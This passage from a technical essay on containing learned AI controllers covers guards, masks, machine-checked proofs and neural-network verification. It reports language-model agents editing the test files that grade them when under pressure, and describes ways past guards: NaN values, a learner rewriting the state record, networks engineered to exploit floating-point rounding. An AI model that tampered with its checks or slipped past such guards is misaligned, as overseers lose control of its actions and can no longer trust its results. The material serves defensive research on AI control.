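None of these flights hit a wall, so the differences come from drones that ran out of time. In one case the corrected acceleration stopped the drone. Its sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network kept proposing the same acceleration and the layer kept correcting it to zero. Training with the layer helped only when examples were scarce. On 72 further mazes, the network that had learned from only 10,000 examples, without the layer, crashed 18 times in 1,296 flights. With the layer added it never crashed, but it reached the goal less often.

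The computation takes little time, since the network and layer together took 22 microseconds per command on a laptop processor. Caution can hurt performance much more. When Findeisen and colleagues fixed the step sizes in advance for the most extreme proposal the network could make, every flight ran out of time.

Projection can also weaken training. If the network proposes a speed of 1.5 or 3, clipping to a maximum of 1 gives the same result, so small changes to the proposal have no effect and the network gets no signal about which way to adjust it. Findeisen and colleagues counter this by also comparing the raw proposal with the expert's action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommended against projection on its two benchmarks because it was complex to implement and intervened more often than simple replacement. Masking isn't an easy alternative for continuous outputs, because the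 paper's researchers knew of no efficient general method for regions that differ much from a box.

All of this assumes that the permitted region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. Many regions aren't convex. Suppose a bed stands in front of a robot, which must steer at least 30 degrees to the left or right. Both −30 and +30 are permitted, but their average is 0, which sends the robot into the bed. A network can easily produce that average. If half its training examples go left and half go right, the single answer with the smallest squared error is straight ahead. Blending the outputs of two projection layers, one for each side, can fail in the same way. Findeisen and colleagues leave blending to future work.

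*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) splits such a region into convex pieces and projects the proposal onto only one of them. A second network estimates how far the proposal is from each piece, and the program picks the piece that seems nearest. If the estimate is wrong, the output lands in a more distant piece but is still permitted. The second network chooses only among pieces that fixed code has already found to be non-empty, so its errors affect performance but not containment.

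In one test, networks had to imitate a given controller without leaving a region made of two pieces. ShardNet's imitation error was 0.3, compared with 0.8 for a method that repairs a network until it passes a safety check. Unconstrained training reduced the error to 0.000008, but the resulting controller often left the region. Chung and Kousik also tested regions with thousands of pieces and found no violations when they had verified beforehand that a safe next step always exists. On an unverified region, 0.667% of runs broke the safety constraint and 0.167% reached a state with no permitted output. Projection cannot help in such a state, so the system needs a separate fallback.

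### Adding a small correction to a trusted controller

Another design, often called residual learning, starts with a trusted controller and lets the learner adjust the controller's output by a limited amount. If the controller outputs u and the program clips the learner's correction to between −ε and ε, the result stays within ε of u. The result is guaranteed to be in the permitted region only if every value within ε of u is. For example, a trusted controller that commands up to 0.9 metres per second under a limit of 1 leaves room for a correction of 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the commanded speed could reach 1.1, so the program would have to clip the sum as well.

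The learner starts from competent behaviour, which should make early training less erratic. But ε limits how much it can improve on the controller. A controller moving at 0.6 metres per second takes 35 seconds to cross an empty 21-metre corridor. A correction of 0.1 metres per second reduces this to 30 seconds, but the permitted speed of 1 metre per second would take only 21. Small corrections can also add up. A sideways push of 0.05 metres per second moves the robot half a metre in ten seconds, unless the trusted controller measures the drift and steers back.

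The design doesn't transfer directly to goals, because *disinfect* isn't a slightly adjusted version of *wait*. An engineer can instead limit how much the learner changes each goal's score. If trusted code gives *wait* a score of 3 and *disinfect* 0, and the learner can change each by at most 1, *wait* still wins by 2 to 1 in the worst case. If the limit is ε and the program always takes the highest score, the trusted choice is secure when its lead is greater than 2ε. When the lead is smaller, the learner can change the choice, so the program still needs a mask or a guard.

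### Failures in the arithmetic and the indexing

A program can follow one of these designs and still select a forbidden goal because of the way computers handle numbers and lists.

Suppose the battery sensor reports "unknown", no row of the table matches, and the program builds a mask that forbids all five goals. The mask replaces every score with −10^8. Softmax code normally starts by subtracting the largest score from each score, which leaves five zeros, so each goal gets probability e^0 / (5 × e^0) = 0.2. The robot selects *disinfect* one time in five, even if the room is occupied. The chance that it does so at least once in ten such decisions is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

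With minus infinity as the mask, the same subtraction becomes −∞ − (−∞), which is undefined. The result is recorded as NaN ("not a number"), and all five probabilities become NaN. This is the better outcome if the program stops with an error, but the program may keep running. NumPy, a widely used Python library, returns the first position as the largest of five NaNs, so the robot would select the first goal in the catalogue.

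A finite mask can fail even when some goals are authorised. Suppose a badly trained network in maintenance mode gives *wait*, *ask* and *recharge* scores of −2 × 10^8. The masked goals, *deliver* and *disinfect*, have the highest scores at −10^8 and get probability 0.5 each. A normal network won't produce such scores, but containment has to hold for every learner. Using minus infinity as the mask value solves this problem as long as the authorised scores are finite. A simpler solution is to remove the forbidden goals from the list before the program compares scores.

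NaN can also get past a guard for speeds. Consider two versions of the rule:

One check replaces the speed with 0 if it is less than 0 or greater than 1, and otherwise passes it on. Another passes the speed on if it is at least 0 and at most 1, and otherwise replaces it with 0.

One version of the check replaces a value with 0 if it is outside the bound, and another keeps the value only if it is inside the bound and otherwise uses 0. They agree on every ordinary number. But any such comparison with NaN is false, so the first version sends NaN to the motors and the second replaces it with 0. When code clips the value instead, the order of the arguments can also change how it handles NaN. In Python, `min(max(v, 0), 1)` returns NaN when `v` is NaN, while `min(1, max(0, v))` returns 0.

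Positions cause a different kind of error. A check that a position is less than 5 accepts −1, which Python interprets as the last item in the list. A mask stored by position also stops matching its goals if somebody reorders the catalogue. Here is the mask for maintenance mode after a programmer has sorted the goals alphabetically:

| Position | Mask | Old catalogue | New catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
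| 0 | allow | *wait* | *ask* |
| 1 | allow | *ask* | *deliver* |
| 2 | allow | *recharge* | *disinfect* |
| 3 | forbid | *deliver* | *recharge* |
| 4 | forbid | *disinfect* | *wait* |

The mask now allows both of the goals that the hospital forbids in maintenance mode. In normal mode with a person in the room, the old mask blocked only the last position, while the new one blocks *wait* and allows *disinfect*. Over all twelve states, the masks allow all 15 unauthorised pairs and block 15 authorised ones. They still allow 45 pairs in total, so a check that only counted entries would miss the error.

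Tests can target each of these faults, and a guard placed after the mask adds a second barrier with little extra work. The guard can look up the selected goal by name in A(s) and substitute *wait* if the name isn't there. It would stop a forbidden goal whether it came from equal probabilities, an undefined number or a reordered list, provided the guard's own table doesn't rely on the same positions. Containment then depends on the guard, and the mask mainly helps the network learn.

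## Proving that every output is authorised

Both the guard and the proof that it keeps every output within the authority set are short enough to write out in full. Most of the difficulty is in the proof's assumptions, especially the assumption that the learner cannot change anything the guard relies on.

### The proof for a single choice

Let p be the learner's proposal in state s, and let f(s) be the fallback for that state. The guard is the function

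> guard(s, p) = p if p is in A(s), and f(s) otherwise.

The designer must choose f so that f(s) is in A(s) for every s. For the hospital robot, *wait* meets this condition.

Containment then follows from two cases. If p is in A(s), the guard returns p, which is in A(s). If p isn't in A(s), the guard returns f(s), which the designer chose to be in A(s). These are the only cases as long as the membership test always returns yes or no. If the test crashes or hangs on a malformed proposal, neither case applies, so the code should treat an error or a timeout as a no.

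The claim has to hold for every learner, including one that chooses at random, remembers earlier states or behaves differently when it detects a test. The guard receives only s and p, so it treats a given p in the same way whichever learner produced it. If the learner delivers nothing, that counts as a no. If guard(s, p) is in A(s) for every p, then guard(s, π(s)) is in A(s) for any policy π. It is therefore enough to prove the claim for every state and proposal. For the robot, this leaves only the 60 pairs of a state and a goal to check, since anything that isn't one of the five goals fails the membership test.

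A guard also avoids a problem that no analysis of the learner could solve in general. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) shows that when an AI agent picks up tools while running, no procedure can decide, for every tool written in a general-purpose programming language, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden effect. Such a procedure could also decide whether any program eventually halts, which is impossible. A guard only has to decide whether the effect a tool is attempting now is forbidden.

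### Many choices and many updates

Suppose the robot works on the ward for a year and trains every night. To extend the proof to the whole year, we need a statement that stays true from one step to the next:

> Before step t, the guard's code, the authority table and the fallback are the ones the hospital installed, and only fixed code has written to the state record.

The statement is true at installation. Suppose it is true before step t. During that step, fixed code reads the sensors and updates the state record, the learner writes a proposal, and the guard passes a goal to the rest of the system. A learning update may then write new parameters. If the learner and its training can write only proposals and parameters, the statement is still true before step t + 1. By induction, it is true before every step. The two cases then show that every output is in the hospital's table for the recorded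 state, however many updates have taken place.

Qin and colleagues call this restriction the write-set discipline. Each item it protects matters:

| What the learner can change | How a badly trained learner could exploit it |
|---|---|
| Guard's code | Skip the membership test |
| Authority table | Add *disinfect* to the rows for occupied rooms |
| Fallback | Replace *wait* with *disinfect*, then make an invalid proposal |
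| State record | Record normal mode and an empty room, for which the table permits all five goals |

The state record is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary data, but a learner that can rewrite it can get the guard to pass all 15 forbidden pairs without any other access. An engineer might accidentally allow this by using a trained vision network to decide whether the room is empty. The network is then a learner that writes part of the state record, and the guard is only as reliable as the network's classifications.

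The learner may influence the state through its choices, for example by asking questions that keep people in the room. The proof still holds because it covers every state.

The proof also assumes that no command bypasses the guard and that the state record is still accurate when the robot acts. If somebody enters the room just after the guard has allowed *disinfect*, the output was in A(s) for the recorded state, but the room is no longer empty.

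Induction is even more useful when authority depends on what the system has already done. In David and colleagues' main example, a client hires a security firm to test its website with an AI agent, and permits 10,000 requests in total. After 9,999 requests the agent may make one more, and then none. The client's contract sets five conditions for each effect:

- its target is in scope
- the contract allows that kind of effect
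- the contract doesn't explicitly forbid it
- the budget can cover it
- any data it declares goes to an approved destination

A monitor checks each proposed effect against these conditions and the history so far. If the effect passes, the monitor adds it to the history. Otherwise nothing happens. An empty history complies with the contract. A refusal leaves the history as it was, and an authorised effect extends it by one entry that has passed all five conditions. Therefore, for any finite list of proposals, every history the monitor can produce complies.

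The monitor must also update the history early enough to stop an agent from repeating a single-use operation, such as a refund, while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for customer-service agents that does this by recording each authorised call before it runs.

### Governed Individuation

A guard can check a goal's name exactly by looking it up in a table, but a guard that authorises effects has to estimate what each action will do, and the estimate may be wrong. *Governed Individuation* extends the containment proof to guards that rely on such estimates, for agents that keep learning after deployment.

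The operator first writes a seed, which contains the agent's mandate, its prohibitions and its ceiling (the most authority it may exercise). The program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the seed does, and recomputes it whenever the agent starts. The agent's memory, network weights and skills are outside the seed, so they can change without changing the hash.

Qin and colleagues arrange effects in a lattice, a partially ordered set in which any two elements have a smallest element above both and a largest element below both. In their implementation, each effect is a set of capabilities, such as writing source code, reading secrets or changing the policy, and an effect lies below any other that contains all its capabilities. The ceiling is the set of capabilities that the operator grants. If the ceiling is {read files, write source code}, an action that only writes source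 code is within it, but one that also changes the policy isn't.

A fixed checker estimates the effect of each proposed action from what the action would touch, ignoring any label the agent has given the action. The gate admits the action if the estimate lies within the ceiling. An estimate is sound if it includes everything the action can do. A sound estimate may include too much, but then the gate refuses some legitimate actions.

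The conservation theorem assumes that the learned components cannot write to the seed, the ceiling, the store of operator signatures or the gate's code. Over a run with n checks,

> P(some executed effect exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ_check(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash.

Here δ_check(n) is a bound on the probability that the checker underestimates at least one effect during the run. The second term covers bugs in the trusted code and ways around the gate, and the third covers the substitution of a different policy with the same fingerprint. The proof starts from the gate's rule, which admits an action only if its estimated effect is within the ceiling. The real effect can therefore exceed the ceiling only if one of these failures has occurred. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities.

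The union bound also shows how errors build up over a long run. If the checker errs with probability one in a million at each check, then over 100,000 checks

> δ_check ≤ 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1.

If the errors are independent, the exact probability is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.095, but the bound holds even if they aren't. After a million checks the bound reaches 1, so it gives no information. An operator who wants a risk of at most one in a thousand over 100,000 checks needs an error rate of one in a hundred million per check.

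The formula has no term for what the agent has learned, and Qin and colleagues emphasise that the bound holds however wrong the agent's beliefs about its limits are. This is correct, but it makes δ_check hard to establish, because the error rate has to hold for every possible proposer. If the checker misjudges one unusual action, an untrained agent might propose that action once in a million attempts, but an agent that has been rewarded for it might propose it every time. An error rate measured on ordinary proposals therefore can't simply go into the formula.

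### New skills and wider ceilings

A second theorem covers agents that write their own programs and store them as skills, building each skill from basic actions by running them in sequence, choosing between them or repeating them a limited number of times. The checker must have a sound estimate for each basic action. Its estimate for a combination must include the effects of every part and any effect that arises only from the combination, because permitted steps can combine into a forbidden one. By induction on the structure of the program, the estimate for every skill is then sound. The agent can therefore add skills without limit, and no program that the gate admits will exceed the ceiling.

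The theorem applies to combinations that the gate examines as a whole. When the agent submits two skills separately, the checker can detect their joint effect only if its record of the situation includes what the earlier skill did.

A third theorem covers changes to the ceiling itself. The agent's program may narrow the ceiling without permission, but any other change needs the operator's signature. This includes a change that removes three capabilities and adds one, because the new ceiling permits something that the old one didn't. The signature covers the old fingerprint, the old and new seeds, the reason, the time and a number used only once, so nobody can reuse an approval for a different agent. The probability that the agent widens its own authority is then at most the sum of three small terms, for forging a signature, finding two seeds with the same fingerprint, and bypassing the code.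 (Grants that lapse after a change to the system are a separate matter.)

The theorem doesn't protect an operator who signs an unwise change. If the agent can narrow its authority without restriction, a badly trained agent could also give up authority it needs, and restoring that authority would take a signature. The program must at least stop the agent from removing the fallback, or the two-case proof no longer works.

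### What the experiments add

Qin and colleagues tested the gate on two small language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had to repair faulty code. Each task included a source file with a bug and a failing check, and repeated messages that the check was still failing put pressure on the models. The gate allowed them to read files and fix code, but not to read secrets or edit the tests, the audit log or the policy.

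Without the gate, the Mistral agent made forbidden edits in 27% of runs and the Qwen agent in 31%. Each model rarely or never edited the file that graded its work on tasks it could solve legitimately, but it edited that file in all 12 runs of its hardest task. None of these edits made a check pass. With the gate, no forbidden edit took effect. On one task, Qwen found a legitimate repair in 12 of 12 runs with the gate and 9 of 12 without it. Neither model found a legitimate repair on its hardest task, with or without the gate.

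The zero follows from the design, as Qin and colleagues point out, so it mainly confirms that they connected the gate properly. It is also a count of effects that the gate's own checker recognises as forbidden. A separate test examined whether the checker could miss some. The researchers made 32 attempts to produce a forbidden effect without being detected, and ran them against four checkers:

| Checker | Attempts admitted | False-allow rate |
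|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden names and stated intentions | 24 | 0.75 |
| Search for forbidden text | 16 | 0.50 |
| Analysis of which files the action would affect | 8 | 0.25 |
| The same analysis, plus monitoring while the action runs | 0 | 0.00 |

This is good evidence for checking effects instead of names, but it doesn't establish an error rate anywhere near one in a million. The 32 attempts applied eight methods to four kinds of forbidden effect, and the results were the same for all four kinds, so they effectively test only eight methods. Even if the attempts had been a random sample of everything an agent might try, a checker that misses 9% of them would have about a 5% chance of catching all 32. Supporting a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million random attempts without a miss. Qin and colleagues also say that no checker can be both sound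 and fully general for an open-ended set of actions. Their monitor watches files that the agent's own process opens, and would need extending to cover other programs the agent starts.

Because the gate monitors a program as it runs, it may stop the program partway through. The steps already carried out were all within the ceiling, but the job is left unfinished, which an operator might not want.

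Agents can also learn from refusals. In a further experiment, models summarised the refusals they had received as a general rule and consulted it on new tasks. The share of forbidden proposals fell from 0.34 to 0.00 for Mistral, from 0.43 to 0.26 for Qwen and from 0.55 to 0.43 for Phi. With only seven new tasks per model, none of these differences was statistically significant. Rules based on refusals with the reasons shuffled worked at least as well, so the models had probably just become more cautious about the kinds of effect that the gate had refused. The gate doesn't consult the rule, so a poor rule can't cause a forbidden effect, but it does make the agent less useful because the gate refuses more of its proposals.

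### Whether the theorem is true by definition

A gate's outputs lie within its own allow-list by definition, so the conservation theorem could be called circular. Qin and colleagues reply that it compares the agent's effects with a boundary the operator fixed in advance, while the agent's proposals, skills and rules all change.

They describe two designs that would widen that boundary without the operator's approval. One lets a learned component extend the allow-list, and the other lets a combined skill inherit the permissions of its parts without a new check. Both could look like improvements at first because there would be fewer refusals.

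This is a good reply, but it means that the proof depends mostly on its assumptions. Once an engineer has shown that the table in force never permits anything the approved table forbids, the rest of the proof takes two lines. Anyone judging a claim of proven containment should therefore spend most of their time on how the developer knows that the learner can't write to the table.

### Guarantees that depend on the learner's accuracy

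Other guarantees hold only while a learned part of the system remains accurate enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) studies a simulated agent that should bring people water when they ask, but also earns rewards for a task of its own. A learned measure scores each action from 0 to 1, and a fixed rule uses the scores to block unacceptable actions. The correct score is 1 for an action that leads to no harm, 0.2 for one that leaves a request unserved and 0 for giving someone poisoned water. The rule permits actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring action if none does.

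If every score is within 0.3 of the correct one, the rule permits the right actions whenever a harmless action exists. But this margin is too wide if every available action does some harm. The measure could score an unserved request at 0.01 and poisoned water at 0.29, and the agent would choose the poisoned water. Errors have to stay below 0.1 to rule this out.

Further training can use up the margin. Balogh mixed the training signal with a source that gives every action a score of 1. If that source has weight f, the score for leaving a request unserved tends towards

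> 0.2 × (1 − f) + 1 × f = 0.2 + 0.8f,

which reaches 0.5 when f = 0.375. With f = 0.35, the measure kept permitting the right actions for all 1,500 updates. With f = 0.40 the guarantee failed at update 27. Each update moves the score a tenth of the way towards its new target of 0.52, so after t updates the score is 0.52 − 0.32 × 0.9^t, which first exceeds 0.5 when t = 27. In the runs where the guarantee failed, it took another 129 to 535 updates before wrong choices exceeded one in a thousand. Somebody who watched only the agent's behaviour would have noticed nothing for most of that time.

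The rule that blocks actions is more robust than the measure. Balogh proves that if the set of permitted actions is correct, a veto works however large the agent's other rewards become. A fixed penalty fails when those rewards are large enough. If the reward for helping is 3 and the penalty for harm is 1,000, the agent prefers harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 1,003.

A learned measure may be the only option when nobody can write the authority table, but it needs checking after every update. Balogh's protected version accepts an update only if the system can still recover all the required judgements with a set margin. This check is feasible in a small simulated world, where 27 scores cover every case.

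Statistical guarantees also depend on the learner. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to stop a coding agent's run when it seems likely to fail. They prove bounds on how often the monitor stops a run unnecessarily or misses one that it should stop. The bounds assume that future runs resemble the training runs closely enough that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. This assumption could fail if the agent is retrained or tries to avoid being stopped. In their test, the monitor reduced the text that the model had to process by about 34%, with a false-positive rate of 13.64%. That trade-off may be acceptable when the aim is to save money, but containment needs a guarantee that covers every run.

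### Checking the proof by machine

A proof on paper can contain a mistake, or leave out an assumption that its author took for granted. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. The two-case proof can be written in Lean as follows:

```lean
variable {State Goal : Type}

def guarded (A : State → Goal → Bool) (fallback : State → Goal)
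    (s : State) (p : Goal) : Goal :=
  if A s p then p else fallback s

theorem containment (A : State → Goal → Bool) (fallback : State → Goal)
    (h : ∀ s, A s (fallback s) = true) (s : State) (p : Goal) :
    A s (guarded A fallback s p) = true := by
  by_cases hp : A s p = true
  · simp [guarded, hp]
  · simp [guarded, hp, h]
```

The line that begins with `h` is the assumption that every authority set contains its fallback. Without this assumption, Lean rejects the second case. The learner does not appear in the proof because `p` stands for any proposal.

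Lean adds little to a proof this short beyond making us write down `h`, but it adds more when the guard has complicated rules. LeanGuard, a system by Sankar and colleagues, enforces 45 rules on 43 tools. Some of the rules depend on earlier events, such as a customer confirming an exchange. The researchers separately defined what the rules mean and proved in Lean that the guard allows a call only if the call satisfies that definition. The proof is about the same Lean code that runs as the guard, so no programmer has to translate it into another language and risk introducing an error. The proof also covers missing data. A rule such as "the account is not blocked" could easily let a call through when the account's status is missing, but LeanGuard refuses any call whose rules it can't evaluate.

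In simulated customer-service tasks, five language models without a guard made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With LeanGuard they made none. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard, 70.9% when the guard explained its refusals, and 68.9% when it refused without explanation. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance. A language model that judged the conversations found violations of the original written policy in 9.7% of those without a guard, and still found them in 6.5% of those where the guard explained its refusals. The judge made some mistakes, but the formal rules also left out some of the policy's requirements. In other cases the guard relied on a false record that the customer had agreed. Those records came from another language model used in place of a real confirmation screen, so a learned component was writing to the state record.

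Lean also makes it less important who wrote the proof, because it checks the result. *Tether* (2026) could therefore safely use a language model to draft a proof that a security policy maintains seven safety conditions over sequences of any length. But a person still has to check that the theorem means what its name suggests, and that the proof has no gaps. Lean lets an author fill a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Sankar and colleagues run a script that rejects both. Chen and colleagues use a tool that compares each finished proof with the original statement, to make sure nobody has weakened the claim or added assumptions. Their theorem is still statistical, so a machine-checked proof doesn't necessarily guarantee containment.

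Projects also differ in how much they check. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, verifies its central theorems in Lean but not its probability bounds. The Lean proofs in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) don't cover the cryptographic code or whether the approval service keeps its records correctly. A Lean version of Qin and colleagues' theorem could likewise verify the union bound without showing that any of its three terms is small.

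David and colleagues are unusually explicit about this division:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Every history that the monitor produces complies with the contract | Proved in Lean |
| This remains true after any series of changes to the system that keep the monitor in place | Proved in Lean |
| Every relevant effect reaches the monitor before it happens | Assumed |
| The monitor receives a correct description of each effect | Assumed |
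| The contract expresses what the client wanted | Not covered |

In the proof about changes to the system, a true-or-false value records whether the monitor is in place. Lean can verify that a permitted change never sets this value to false, but not that the value matches the installed system. An engineer has to inspect that system to find out whether an effect can get past the monitor.

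## Checking a trained network that has no guard

Some systems act on a network's highest-scoring goal with no mask or guard in between, so a proof of containment for them has to be about the network's own numbers. A tester can check the hospital robot's twelve states one at a time. But if the robot's inputs were its exact battery charge and its distance from the nearest person, the proof would have to cover a whole region of inputs at once.

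### What the proof has to show

In some regions, such as maintenance mode at any charge and any distance, the authority set stays the same. For each input in such a region, the lead is the highest score of any authorised goal minus the highest score of any unauthorised goal. The network complies throughout the region if the lead is greater than zero at every input. If the lead is zero, an authorised goal and an unauthorised goal tie, and the program may pick the unauthorised one.

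Verifiers, the programs that look for such proofs, often search for a counterexample. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that does this for networks that sort inputs into classes. To prove that a network reads every image in some region as a 2, the tool sends a solver one query for each of the other nine digits, to check whether any image in the region gives that digit a higher score. "UNSAT" means that no such image exists, and "SAT" comes with an example. For the robot in maintenance mode, two queries would be enough, one to check whether *deliver* can score at least as high as all three authorised goals and one to check the same for *disinfect*.

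If some queries fail, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries again, if necessary until the region contains only one known image and the proof is trivial. A claim that a network has been verified is therefore hard to judge without knowing how large the region was.

### Bounds, splits and cases

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called a ReLU, where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between 0 and 1, and the authorised goal's lead over its only rival is

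> lead = 1.2 − relu(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5 × relu(x1 − x2).

The cheapest method is to compute interval bounds. The program works from the inputs to the output and records the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take:

- x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1.
- x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so half its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.5.
- The lead is therefore at least 1.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.3.

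The bound is negative, so it proves nothing. But the lead never falls that low. The ReLU of x1 + x2 − 1 reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1, while the ReLU of x1 − x2 reaches 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. Interval bounds combine these two worst cases even though they can't happen together. The lead's true minimum is 0.2, when both inputs are 1.

Splitting the region into smaller pieces reduces this error. The same calculation on three ranges of x2 proves the property:

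| Range of x2 | relu(x1 + x2 − 1) at most | relu(x1 − x2) at most | Lead at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.2 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 − 1 − 0.125 = 0.075 |

Branch and bound finds such pieces automatically. It might start by cutting the range of x2 in half. The lower half has a bound of 0.2, so it needs no more cuts. The upper half has a bound of 1.2 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the program cuts it again and gets the pieces in the table. Cutting only x1 would never succeed, because the piece that contains x1 = 1 always has a bound of −0.3.

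Better bounds can reduce the number of pieces. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs with this line gives

> lead ≥ 0.95 − 0.75 × x1 − 0.25 × x2,

which is never below −0.05. That is already much better than −0.3, because the program now keeps track of how both terms depend on the same inputs. If it then cuts x2 in half and draws new lines for each half, the bounds are about 0.37 and 0.03, so two pieces are enough.

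A solver can also split on the ReLUs themselves. Each ReLU is either off, with an output of 0, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. Once the solver fixes which are on, the lead is a linear function, and linear programming finds its exact minimum:

| ReLUs that are on | Lead | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Only that of x1 + x2 − 1 | 2.2 − x1 − x2 | 0.2 |
| Only that of x1 − x2 | 1.2 − 0.5 × x1 + 0.5 × x2 | 0.7 |
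| Both | 2.2 − 1.5 × x1 − 0.5 × x2 | 0.2 |

Two ReLUs give four cases, but 300 could give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Practical tools use bounds to rule out most cases without examining them individually.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks. They tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, five possible advisories and 300 neurons in six layers. Some of the original checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished.

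The same networks are now a standard test in an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and took about two seconds on many of these problems. A deliberately simple tool that used linear bounds without splitting proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

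α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. A selection shows how much the difficulty varies:

| Network | Property | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ten rules about the advisory | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | Safety conditions over all states within set bounds | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
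| TinyImageNet classifier | Small changes to an image don't change its class | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels don't change the class | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | Small changes to an image don't change its class | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. The transformers were harder than a network nearly two thousand times their size, partly because they use more complicated functions than ReLUs.

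The results for image classifiers are also weaker evidence for containment than they may appear, because each one covers only small changes to one image. The hospital would need a proof about every image of a room with a person in it, and nobody can specify those images as a range of values for each pixel. The safety certificates cover the whole region of interest, but only for networks with two to six inputs.

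The verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, and 955 for Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers used an AI coding agent to write it in two months. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes it, but a false proof is much harder to detect. For example, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This may be an advance, but the designers of that test had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, so the competition would probably not have caught a tool that claimed proofs it had not found. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

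### Why no method is fast on every network

One of the competition's tests shows why verification is hard in general. It turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the task is to set some true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause is a condition such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". This clause fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. With inputs of 0 or 1, the expression

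> relu(b − a − c)

is 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up one such term per clause, so its output is 0 exactly when all the clauses hold. It also needs to reject inputs between 0 and 1, which it can do with relu(a) − relu(2a − 1). This is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A puzzle with c clauses and v variables then needs only c + 2v ReLUs.

A verifier that could quickly decide, for any such network, whether it can output 0 on both counts could therefore quickly solve any 3-SAT puzzle. No known algorithm can do that, and most computer scientists believe none exists. This limit concerns the worst case, and four tools solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

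How hard a property is to prove also depends on how the network is built, not just on what it computes. Another of the competition's tests rewrites networks so that they give the same output for every input but the same property is harder to prove. Some training methods aim to do the opposite and produce networks that are easier to verify. But even on six networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each. Those failed attempts alone would take about 35 days if run one after another.

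### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The calculations above use exact arithmetic. A computer rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose a network computes its lead as

> 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 − 0.5.

The exact lead is 0.5, so the authorised goal wins. But a program that works from left to right in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 + 100,000,000 to 100,000,000, so it computes a lead of −0.5 and the unauthorised goal wins. If the program first subtracts one large number from the other, it gets 0.5 again.

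A verifier may correctly bound a network's exact output without reliably bounding the output that a particular computer produces. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this gap undermines every leading verifier they know of. They built networks that detect details of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. They also argue that a guarantee about the deployed network would take much more computation.

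Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like this by accident. The rounding error in the two-input example would be around one ten-millionth, far less than the proven lead of 0.075. An engineer can deal with accidental errors by requiring a lead larger than a proven limit on the deployed program's rounding error. Sabotage is a more serious problem, because whoever trains the network can choose weights that make the rounding error large. Containment is supposed to hold for a malicious learner too, so the engineer has to derive the limit from the actual weights and order of operations.

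The competition's organisers faced the same issue when they judged counterexamples. They ran each one on a fixed version of the software. They accepted a counterexample if its output missed the required value by up to 0.0001, but did not treat it as proof that another tool was wrong. They say that even this can't settle cases very close to the boundary.

### Checking a policy in a finite environment

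When the environment has a manageable number of states, a model checker can examine the policy's behaviour over time. It starts in the initial state, computes the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Containment holds in the model if the policy selects no unauthorised goal in any of these states.

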